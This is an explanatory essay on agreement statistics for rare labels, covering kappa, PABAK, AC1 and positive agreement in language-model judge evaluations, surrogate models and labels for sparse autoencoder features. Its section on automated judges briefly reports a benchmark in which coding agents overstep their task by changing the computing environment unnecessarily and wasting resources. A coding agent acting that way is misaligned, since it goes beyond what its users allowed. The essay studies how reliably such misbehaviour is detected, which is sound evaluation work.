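positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains that such measures are used because shared negatives dominate raw agreement when a trait is rare. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* shows that positive agreement is identical to the F1 score.

| Measure | Chance agreement | Five shared flags | No shared flags |
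|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | not used | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| PABAK | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.001998 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.998002 | 0.50 | −0.001 |
| Positive agreement | not used | 0.50 | 0 |

PABAK barely changes because it is raw agreement rescaled, and AC1 barely changes because its chance term approaches zero as flags become rarer, leaving almost nothing to correct. Kappa's chance term instead approaches one.

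Kappa and positive agreement give nearly the same answer here, and the algebra shows why. If both raters flag the same share p of the cases,

kappa = (positive agreement − p) / (1 − p)

When the rare class makes up 0.1% of cases (p = 0.001), kappa and positive agreement on that class can hardly differ. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives a related limit for a classifier that makes only one kind of error, in which kappa approaches positive agreement as correct answers on the common class accumulate. The same limit holds when both kinds of error occur.

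*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* objects that positive agreement ignores shared negatives and that its neutral point is 0.5, whereas other measures use zero. It proposes rescaling the measure to run from −1 to 1, which would be misleading for rare flags. If two raters each flagged 10 of 10,000 cases at random, they would have an average of 0.01 flagged cases in common, so their positive agreement would be about 0.001. If they shared five flags, their positive agreement would be 0.5, which is far above chance, but the rescaled score would be zero.

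None of these measures can show that the raters are right. If 30 transcripts contain deception and both raters flag only the same 10 of them, kappa and positive agreement are both 1, even though both raters missed the other 20. Those 20 are counted in d, along with the true negatives.

### Is a low kappa an artifact?

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti pointed out that raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. Many researchers now call this the kappa paradox. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it "a highly contradictory result" when percent agreement on a rare illness is high but kappa is low.

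Gwet objects to how kappa estimates chance agreement. The formula uses every rating, as though the raters had assigned all of them at random. Moons and Vandervieren report that Gwet rejects this premise because most ratings aren't guesses. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, he also holds that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's estimate can approach 1. AC1's estimate stays within that limit, and AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa.

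Kraemer and colleagues, according to Moons and Vandervieren, reply that any measure has trouble achieving high reliability when the population is very homogeneous. A bathroom scale with an error of one kilogram can sort a crowd by weight quite well, but with the same error it can't sort people who all weigh between 70 and 71 kilograms.

Suppose two raters each catch 90% of positives and wrongly flag 1% of negatives, and their errors are independent.

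| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Critics of kappa are right that a low value doesn't prove the raters were careless or the instructions vague, since the raters are equally skilled in both rows. But at 0.1% prevalence, most of the flags are false alarms, and when one rater flags a case, the other flags it only 8% of the time. Anyone planning to use those flags as a list of positives needs to know this, and neither raw agreement nor AC1 shows it.

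Much of the dispute over these statistics disappears once the evaluator specifies what to measure. Raw agreement estimates how often two raters will give the same label to a randomly chosen case, and PABAK and AC1 measure nearly the same thing when flags are rare. Kappa measures how much more the raters agree than they would if each flagged the same number of cases at random. Positive agreement estimates how often a second rater will confirm a flag, which is usually what an evaluator wants to know about a rare behavior.

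*Code as a Weapon* (2026) had five automated judges label prompts from eight collections of requests for malicious code. In four collections, more than 99% of the consensus labels were "CODE", and kappa was near zero. The paper describes kappa as uninformative for these collections and reports raw agreement instead, which is reasonable if the purpose is to confirm that the collections are almost uniform. In three of the four, every consensus label was "CODE", so there were no rare cases to recognize. In the fourth, two of the 1,995 prompts had a different consensus label, far too few to show whether the judges can recognize an exception.

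Researchers disagree about which measure to report when labels are skewed. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, reports kappa rather than F1 on the grounds that most ratings were likely to be negative and kappa is robust to imbalance. Its three judges had kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 against the human consensus. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) avoided kappa because it "is known to collapse" on skewed labels, and reported PABAK and AC1 instead.

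One of their results shows what that choice can hide. Two people compared 100 pairs of answers in which one answer was only slightly better. Raw agreement was 96%, PABAK 0.92 and AC1 0.958, but both people preferred the slightly better answer in just one pair. The published figures are consistent with four pairs in which only one person preferred it and 95 in which neither did. Positive agreement would then be 0.33 and kappa about 0.31. Zhao and colleagues recognized how rarely the two people shared this preference and used it as evidence that the pairs lay near the limit of what people can distinguish, but a reader who saw only PABAK and AC1 would have missed it.

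Verbal scales add to the confusion. Many authors use a scale by Landis and Koch on which a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applied the same scale to both measures. For one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, a kappa of 0.565 counted as "moderate" and an AC1 of 0.757 as "substantial". The radiology review calls that use of the scale inappropriate because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable. The two measures can also rank pairs of raters differently. One of the other pairs of clinicians had a kappa of 0.600 and an AC1 of 0.840, while another had a kappa of 0.737 and an AC1 of 0.820.

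### What happens with automated judges

Language models now do much of the labeling in safety evaluations. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models, used as judges, gave the same verdict on a response after it was translated. One set contained 300 responses to requests such as estimating a credit score, each in English and five other languages. Among other things, the judges had to decide whether each response was a refusal, and almost none were. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two ratings per case.

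On refusals, Command-A and Gemma each agreed with themselves across languages 99.89% of the time, with an alpha of 0.00. Gemini agreed with itself 99.88% of the time, with an alpha of 0.86. A single "yes" among a judge's 1,800 verdicts on 300 responses is enough to produce Command-A's and Gemma's figures, because it creates mismatches in only five of the 15 language pairs for one response. Gemini's figures fit about seven "yes" verdicts, with six for one response, in every language, and one for another response. The whole difference in alpha may therefore come from one response. A fourth judge, GPT-4o-Mini, gave the same verdict every time, which left its alpha undefined because the formula then divides zero by zero.

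Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that skewed labels can deflate kappa and alpha, but they also conclude that high raw agreement on skewed labels can occur "without meaningful reliability". They advise reporting raw agreement alongside kappa or alpha. With so few refusals, the number of "yes" verdicts would be more informative than either.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that records when coding agents overstep their task, has the same lack of positives. Three people labeled 200 agent runs, and the researchers compared three automated judges with the majority labels. Two of the violations, changing the computing environment unnecessarily and wasting resources, were rare.

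| Judge | Environment: agreement | Environment: kappa | Resources: agreement | Resources: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 93.5% | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 48.0% | 0.01 |

Do and colleagues describe the agreement on these violations as strong overall and attribute the low kappas largely to the prevalence paradox. But given that violations were the rarer label, the percentages and kappas together determine the underlying counts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with the human labels on four runs for each violation. If it had flagged even one of the same runs as the humans, kappa would have been about 0.33. Kappa was slightly negative, so the model and the humans had no flagged runs in common.

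Working through all three judges gives the following counts, the only whole numbers that fit the published figures:

| Judge | Environment: runs flagged | Of the 1 run people flagged | Resources: runs flagged | Of the 3 runs people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 14 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51 | 0 | 105 | 2 |

Only the judge with 48% agreement caught any wasted resources, and it did so by flagging more than half of all runs. The two judges with high agreement shared no flags with the human labels, so the low kappas are not just an artifact. But they don't show that those judges are useless, because the sample contains too few positives to measure recall. A judge that catches half of all violations would still miss three in a row one time in eight.

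Gemini-3-Flash, which Do and colleagues chose as their main judge, flagged 14 runs for environment violations, but people had flagged none of them. That is a false positive rate of 7%. Several of the benchmark's reported rates for this violation are below 10%, so many of the reported violations could be false alarms, although the false positive rate may vary between tasks. Statistical methods can correct for judge errors, but they require an estimate of the judge's recall.

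A larger sample doesn't remove the problem if one label still dominates. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, compared shopping advice from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The researchers work at Unusual, a company concerned with how brands appear in AI answers, and wanted to know whether the two providers' models overlook a brand for the same reason. They examined 7,763 combinations of a prompt and a brand that neither provider's models recommended, and sorted each failure into three stages:

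| | Anthropic: never found | Anthropic: found, not mentioned | Anthropic: mentioned, not recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: never found | 7,313 | 117 | 82 |
| OpenAI: found, not mentioned | 114 | 21 | 36 |
| OpenAI: mentioned, not recommended | 30 | 4 | 46 |

The providers' labels matched on 95.1% of the failures. But chance alone would produce 93.0% agreement, because about 96% of each provider's failures were labeled "never found", so kappa was just 0.29. In the 450 combinations where at least one provider had a label other than "never found", the labels matched 14.9% of the time. Positive agreement for each label was 0.98 for "never found", 0.13 for "found, not mentioned" and 0.38 for "mentioned, not recommended".

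Jack and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement is mostly about brands that neither provider found. They rely instead on the rise in agreement from 81.2% for leading brands to 99.6% for small regional ones. But the share of failures that both providers labeled "never found" rose from 76.8% to 99.6%, which accounts for the whole increase. Among the remaining failures, the providers matched on about 19% for leading brands and about 5% for mid-market ones. The rise is good evidence that both providers overlook obscure brands, but not that they agree better about the less common kinds of failure.

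### Stand-in models and the constant predictor

A stand-in model can fail in the same way as an automated judge, except that its answers are compared with the original model's rather than with human labels. In 2022 Balagopalan and colleagues proposed two measures to expose this. One subtracts the fidelity of the worst-served group from the overall fidelity, and the other averages the gaps between all pairs of groups. The first measure reached 21% and the second 7%. Averaging over pairs can hide a badly served group. If one group out of five is 21 points below four equal ones, the average gap is only 8.4 points.

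Training the stand-ins on balanced groups, or giving extra weight to poorly served groups, narrowed the gaps in some settings but didn't eliminate them.

Their paper includes a theorem about demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of "yes" answers. A stand-in reproduces the original model's difference exactly when its average signed error is the same for both groups. But signed errors can cancel. If a model answers "yes" to 10 cases and its stand-in answers "yes" to 10 others, their "yes" rates match and the average signed error is zero, even though the stand-in misses all 10 of the model's positives.

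A more direct safeguard is to compare the stand-in with a predictor that ignores its input. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, first measures disagreement, the mean squared difference between the probabilities that the stand-in and the original model give. Target-Model Skill then compares this figure with the disagreement of a reference predictor:

skill = 1 − (disagreement of the stand-in) / (disagreement of the reference)

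A skill of 1 means the stand-in matches the model exactly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse. When the reference gives the same probability everywhere, a stand-in that always answers "no" is almost a copy of it. Both disagree only slightly with a model that rarely answers "yes", so the ratio of their disagreements is close to 1 and the skill is close to 0.

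Burger tested the measure on a small neural network that separated two interlocking crescents of points. He chose 50 inputs that the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. He drew 3,000 random points around each input, fitted a logistic regression to the network's answers, and scored it on another 4,500 points. The reference was the network's average probability over the points used for fitting.

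| Distance from the explained input | Share of points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighborhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The stand-in was least accurate near the input it was supposed to explain. At that exact input, its probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. The overall disagreement of 0.0536 doesn't show this because the innermost region contributes less than a tenth of it. Even a perfect match there would only reduce the overall figure to about 0.049.

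In this experiment, the innermost region was small because of how Burger drew the points, not because the network rarely gave a particular answer. He also chose inputs on the boundary between the classes, where the network is hardest to approximate with a simple stand-in. The weighting works the same way for a rare class, but the gap may be a different size.

Burger also found that explanations can differ even when their fidelity is similar. Using census data, he fitted LIME stand-ins for 250 people, then shuffled some feature values among the sampled points and refitted. The top feature changed for 16% to 20% of the people, while the average disagreement on real neighboring cases stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Redrawing the sample without shuffling changed the top feature for 8%.

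Skill has a weakness of its own when the class is very rare. Consider again a model that answers "yes" to 100 of 100,000 cases, with a reference that always gives a probability of 0.001. The stand-ins below answer only "yes" or "no":

| Stand-in | Agreement | Skill, all cases | Skill, the 100 "yes" cases | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 99.90% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
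| Finds 50, with 50 false alarms | 99.90% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Finds 90, with 10 false alarms | 99.98% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Finds all 100, with 999 false alarms | 99.00% | −9.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The stand-in that always answers "no" gets a skill of zero, as it should. But the stand-in that finds half the positives also scores zero, because squared error counts a false alarm the same as a miss. The one that finds every positive scores −9, because its squared error is ten times the reference's. Skill over all cases can therefore show that a high agreement score means little, but a low skill doesn't show that the stand-in has learned nothing about the rare class.

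Scoring the "yes" cases separately, with the same reference, distinguishes all four stand-ins. The reference can't be recalculated from the "yes" cases alone because their average is 1, which matches the model perfectly and would make the denominator zero. The separate score doesn't penalize false "yes" answers, so a stand-in that always answers "yes" would get a perfect 1, but its positive agreement would be only 0.002.

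## Can we tell whether the label on a rarely active feature is right?

A label describes a single unit inside a network, whereas a stand-in model imitates the network's answers. The unit may be a neuron, but many researchers think neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the original network's activations using a few features from a large learned set.

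Most of these features are rarely active. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a small language model, Pythia-160M. More than three-quarters of the features were active on fewer than 0.12% of tokens (words or pieces of words). Scoring a label for such a feature therefore involves the same imbalance as looking for a rare behavior.

### How a feature gets a label and a score

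Labeling usually starts from the inputs on which the feature is most active. A language model reads them and describes what they have in common. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) prompts the model for a single pattern in at most 30 words. A second prompt then gives a model the label and eight passages, and the model picks those on which the feature should be active.

To score a label, an evaluator compares where the feature is active with where the concept in the label occurs, according to human raters, an annotated dataset or another model. The label serves as a prediction of the feature, so a false positive (FP) is an input with the concept but no active feature, and a false negative (FN) is the reverse. Recall is therefore the share of the feature's active inputs that the label covers, and precision is the share of covered inputs on which the feature is active. Two other scores combine them,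 where TP is the number of true positives:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

IoU stands for intersection over union. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates these scores with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The example neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
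| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a feature activates on pets, recall can't distinguish the correct label "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog". Many human studies measure only recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, because they show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits. A quality filter in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also checks labels only against activating examples, although the judging model is instructed to be wary of vague labels such as "things" or "important words".

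### Two tests for the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues collected 18 scores, most of them from earlier studies, and tested whether each one penalizes a label that is too narrow or too broad. Both tests start with the correct label for a neuron and damage it:

- The missing-labels test removes the concept from a random half of the inputs that contain it, as if the label said "dog" instead of "pet".
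- The extra-labels test adds the concept to random other inputs until the label covers twice as many, as if it said "animal".

Each score was first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score passed if the damage lowered it by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched a concept exactly.

The real neurons came from eight settings. Four used image classifiers trained on ImageNet or Places365, with neurons from the final layer and a hidden layer. Two used detectors of bird attributes in the CUB dataset, and two used the output neurons of the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. The table gives the share of real neurons for which each score fell, averaged over the settings.

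| Score | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Active inputs that the label covers | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | Covered inputs on which the neuron is active | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| F1 | Recall and precision combined | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | Overlap divided by combined coverage | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Accuracy | Inputs on which label and neuron match | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
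| Balanced accuracy | Mean accuracy on active and inactive inputs | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | The same, with label and neuron swapped | 64.2% | 99.5% | No |
| AUROC | Ranking of active above inactive inputs | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Inverse AUROC | The same, with label and neuron swapped | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Correlation | Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random | The same, on a biased sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
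| Spearman correlation | Correlation of ranks | 64.1% | 49.2% | No |
| Spearman, top-and-random | The same, on a biased sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | No |
| Cosine similarity | Correlation without subtracting the means | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| WPMI | Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% | Unclear |
| MAD | Mean activation with the concept minus mean without | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| AUPRC | Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
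| Inverse AUPRC | The same, with label and neuron swapped | 99.2% | 95.6% | Unclear |

WPMI passed or failed depending on its settings. Inverse AUPRC failed only on simulated neurons that were active about half the time, so it is unusual in working better on rare features than on common ones.

The final layer of the Places365 classifier is an exception to these averages. In the missing-labels test, F1 fell for only 57% of its neurons, while correlation fell for 99%. Unlike correlation, F1 and IoU need a cutoff above which a neuron counts as active.

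### Why rarity makes a broad label look right

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, and its label applies to all of those inputs plus an equal number of others. As fractions of all inputs, true positives and false positives are each p, false negatives are 0, and true negatives are 1 − 2p. A correct label would score 1 on every measure below.

| Score | Value for the label that is twice too broad | p = 0.1 | p = 0.0001 |
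|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 − p | 0.9 | 0.9999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 − p/(2(1 − p)) | 0.944 | 0.99995 |
| Correlation | √((1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p))) | 0.667 | 0.707 |
| Cosine similarity | 1/√2 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| F1 | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| IoU | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUPRC | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy loses only p because the label is wrong on only a share p of inputs. Balanced accuracy gives active and inactive inputs equal weight, but the false positives are still a tiny fraction of the inactive inputs, so it loses about p/2. AUROC equals balanced accuracy when the label gives only yes-or-no predictions, so it has the same weakness. F1 and IoU leave out the true negatives, so p cancels. They depend on the ratio of false positives to true positives, which is the same however rare the feature is.

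A label that covers only half of the active inputs lowers accuracy by p/2, so accuracy barely reflects this error either when p is small. Balanced accuracy drops to 0.75 at any p, because active inputs count for half the score and the label misses half of them. Balanced accuracy therefore detects labels that are too narrow, but not ones that are too broad.

In principle, accuracy still ranks the correct label first, since 1 is more than 0.9999. But in a sample of 10,000 inputs, that gap is a single input, and one annotation error can reverse it. The choice of 0.001 as the required drop therefore affects which scores fail. On the final layer of one ImageNet classifier, accuracy dropped enough in the extra-labels test for 99.9% of neurons when the required drop was 0.0001, but for only 6.3% when it was 0.01. F1 doesn't depend on the required drop in this way, because its drop on an ideal feature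 is always one third.

The results on real neurons fit this account. Each concept in the CUB data occurs in at least 5% of images, and balanced accuracy fell for every neuron in both tests on that data. Each ImageNet class occurs in 0.1% of images, and balanced accuracy fell for only 24% of neurons in that classifier's final layer in the extra-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random additions with real broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The five scores that had passed before passed again. Balanced accuracy's test result improved from 0% to 65%, probably because many real categories are far more than twice as broad as the class they contain.

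### How top-and-random sampling favors broad labels

Even a sound score is unreliable if the evaluator computes it on the wrong inputs. Calculating F1 or correlation exactly requires checking every input for the concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this costs about $600 per label with three paid raters per image. Using a language model to predict a feature's activity token by token is also expensive.

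Top-and-random sampling is an alternative that takes less work. The evaluator takes half the examples from the feature's strongest activations and half at random from the whole dataset. The first half guarantees some positives, which a small random sample would usually lack. Bills and colleagues used this method in a 2023 study of neurons in language models, and Anthropic researchers later used it for sparse autoencoders.

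Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested a version with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs, and its label covers those inputs plus an equal number of others, then the label is wrong about 1% of the dataset. None of these mistakes are among the 25 top inputs, and the chance that the 25 random inputs include at least one is 1 − 0.99^25, or 22%. The other 78% of the time, the sample contains no evidence against the label, and the label's correlation with the feature is 1.

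The simulation results match this calculation. Correlation on a top-and-random sample fell for 92.8% of the simulated neurons that were active on 10% of inputs, 22.6% of those active on 1%, and 2.7% of those active on 0.1%. A label that is too narrow still lowers the correlation, because about half of the 25 top inputs will lack the concept. Correlation on this sample therefore behaves more like recall, which penalizes narrow labels but not broad ones. This explains why Huang and colleagues earlier found that labels with very high top-and-random correlations had relatively low F1 scores.

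The bias comes from treating the sample as the whole dataset, and evaluators can remove it by weighting each input according to its chance of selection. Generating new inputs that contain the concept causes the opposite problem. Evaluators who do this usually count every ordinary input as a negative, although some contain the concept too. The scores that are robust to these errors, including inverse AUROC and MAD, favor narrow labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest measuring recall on real inputs and precision on generated ones, then combining the two into F1.

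### Rater errors can swamp a rare concept

Checking every input would not be enough if the checks were unreliable. In a small trial of the crowdsourcing method, raters were wrong 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard".

Suppose 100 of 100,000 images contain a concept, a feature is active on exactly those 100, and raters make random errors on 13% of images. With one rater per image, raters would correctly mark about 87 of the 100 images as containing the concept and mistakenly mark about 13,000 others. Using the majority vote of three raters would reduce the error rate to 4.6%, but would still leave about 4,600 false marks. The feature's correct label would then get an F1 of about 0.04.

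Real raters probably make fewer mistakes on images that look nothing like the concept, so this overstates the effect. But it shows that F1 and correlation are sensitive to false positives from any source, including rater mistakes. The crowdsourcing study addresses this by applying Bayes' rule to the ratings. With a prior probability of 0.1% that an image contains the concept, three "yes" ratings out of three raise that probability to only 23%.

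### Neurons with a known function

The damaged labels in the two tests are artificial, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also tested whether each score could be used to find the correct labels in a list of real ones. They used neurons whose function is known, such as the output neuron for one ImageNet class or one GPT-2 token. In each of ten settings, they scored every pairing of a neuron with a label, then measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. This measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and nearly 0 for a random one.

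| Score | Average over ten settings |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Precision | 0.804 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 |
| Recall | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 |

F1 and IoU share a row because they always rank labels in the same order. The scores that passed both tests do best, but F1 barely beats precision, which failed one of the tests.

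The individual ImageNet settings are more informative than the averages. When every neuron and label stood for a single class, recall and correlation on a top-and-random sample both scored 0.999. Oikarinen and colleagues then added neurons and labels for broader categories. Recall dropped to 0.083 and top-and-random correlation to 0.437, while ordinary correlation fell only from 1.000 to 0.940. A benchmark without overly broad labels can therefore make a score look excellent even if the score fails to detect such labels.

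Cosine similarity is also flawed because it changes when a constant is added to every activation. Adding 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons lowered its score from 0.90 to 0.04 and changed no other score. The added constant makes a neuron look active everywhere, so cosine similarity matches it with concepts that are present everywhere. Correlation avoids this by subtracting the mean first.

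Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient. They also caution that output neurons may differ systematically from the hidden neurons that researchers most want to understand. Their framework covers only what activates a neuron, so a label could pass without describing the neuron's effect on the model's output.

The evidence is also limited for rare features. The language-model settings used 204,800 tokens of text and only the 500 most common output tokens, so that each output token would have enough positives. A feature that is active once in a million tokens would probably not be active anywhere in that text. In the simulations, positives made up as little as 0.01% of inputs, but each simulation had 500,000 inputs, so there were still about 50 positives.

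F1 scores are not comparable across features that are active at different rates. A label that applies to every input has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active. This is 0.67 for a feature active on half of all inputs and 0.0002 for one active on 0.01%. The same F1 is therefore much stronger evidence for the label of a rare feature.

Some benchmarks don't score the rarest features. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests explanations of image features by asking a language model which of two images activates a feature more. Before drawing 1,000 features at random, it discards those that are never or almost never active. This choice is understandable because these features provide few images to test, but it means the results apply only to more active features.

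### Does the rare feature exist?

A low score may mean that the label is right but the feature is incomplete. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a common cause called absorption. Because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features, a "math" feature may stay inactive on passages where a more specific "algebra" feature is active. The label "math" would have low precision even though it names the right concept, and someone using the feature as a detector would miss the algebra passages.

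A concept may also have no feature of its own. An autoencoder learns by minimizing an average over its training data:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

Here λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. If a new feature reduces the loss by g whenever its concept appears, and the concept appears in a share p of the data, the average loss falls by p × g. For a concept that appears once in a million tokens to be as worth learning as one that appears once in 10,000, its feature must therefore reduce the loss by 100 times as much per appearance. This makes rare concepts less likely to be learned, for the same reason that they barely affect an average fidelity score.

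*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes how even very large autoencoders could fail to learn rare concepts. Some common concepts vary continuously, and an autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by covering them with more and more narrow features. Under certain conditions, adding these features lowers the loss more than learning rare concepts would.

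Song and colleagues measured the imbalance in artificial data with 800 true features, split into ten equal groups that differed in frequency. Their autoencoder could learn only 80 features. It divided these among the groups roughly in proportion to each group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. The most common group was ten times as frequent as the rarest, so by this rule it would receive 38 learned features and the rarest 1.5, a ratio of about 25.

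They also trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M several times from different random starting points and matched each feature with the most similar feature in another run. A similarity of 1 means the two features point in the same direction.

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
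| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Training used 500 million tokens, so at these rates a feature in the rarest group would have been active between 50 and 1,200 times. Those 127 features make up less than 1% of the total, so they hardly affect the paper's overall similarity of about 0.80.

The labels also differ between runs. Song and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how close in meaning the labels of matched features were. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12. The rarest features have an average similarity in the lower range, though individual features vary widely. So retraining the autoencoder could replace a rare feature with one that has a different label, even if both labels are accurate.

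Such instability also has causes other than frequency. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that, on average, 47 of an autoencoder's 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. They traced this to a few extremely large activations, which each run rebuilt from different features. Handling those activations separately raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

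Rare concepts don't always have higher absorption rates, either. *C²R* (2026) compared 26 features, one for each letter of the alphabet, and found that rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, no higher than those of common letters such as C and S. But even the rarest letter is common compared with the features in the top row of the table, so this result is weak evidence about them.

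### Can better training recover rare features?

Two approaches try to give rare concepts more influence during training. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes one of them, which is to build specialized autoencoders for chosen subjects. It cites an earlier study by Anthropic researchers, whose autoencoder had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods but none for smaller places such as individual coffee shops. The Anthropic researchers estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might take a billion features.

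Their alternative is to make the concept less rare:

1. Collect a small set of examples of the subject. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens.
2. Search a large general dataset for similar text. This produced 13.9 million tokens.
3. Continue training a general-purpose autoencoder on that text.

They then checked how many of the tokens in physics papers were among the ten tokens most strongly promoted by at least one feature. The specialized autoencoder covered noticeably more of the rare tokens than one trained further on general text. In another experiment, they used autoencoders to remove gender cues from a classifier that predicted people's professions. Specialized autoencoders raised accuracy by 12.5% on the group with the lowest accuracy.

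They also tried changing the loss so that the worst-reconstructed examples count for more:

tilted loss = (1/t) × ln(average of e^(t × loss))

If 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 1.004. The tilted loss with t = 5 is 3.6, so training prioritizes reducing the loss on the one bad example. Features trained this way cover more concepts but distinguish them less precisely.

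The method can only specialize in a subject that someone has already named and found examples of. The token check is also indirect, because a feature that promotes a rare word may not be active everywhere the word's concept occurs.

In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) change the learning rule instead. In standard training, a rarely active feature gets few useful updates and learns slowly. Their rule compensates for activation frequency, and they prove that it gives rare and common features the same learning rate near a solution. On artificial data with known features, a model trained with this rule detected the rare ones with few misses or false alarms. Faster learning can't help with a concept that is missing from the training data.

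### Checking features against human annotations

With artificial data, researchers can check a feature against the truth, which they can rarely do in a real model. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, come closer to this in real models by starting from concepts that people have annotated. They trained autoencoders on the internal representations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each of 312 bird attributes in the CUB data, they searched for the feature, or combination of up to three features, with the highest F1, then averaged these scores over all attributes.

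This average gives a rare attribute as much weight as a common one. Because a larger autoencoder is more likely to produce a match by chance, Klotz and colleagues subtract a baseline, the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

The second test uses pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a plain breast edited to look spotted. If the matched features represent the attribute, they should switch on or off with the edit. Both tests clearly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, which three earlier measures did not do consistently. But the two tests disagreed on one type of autoencoder, whose larger versions matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits.

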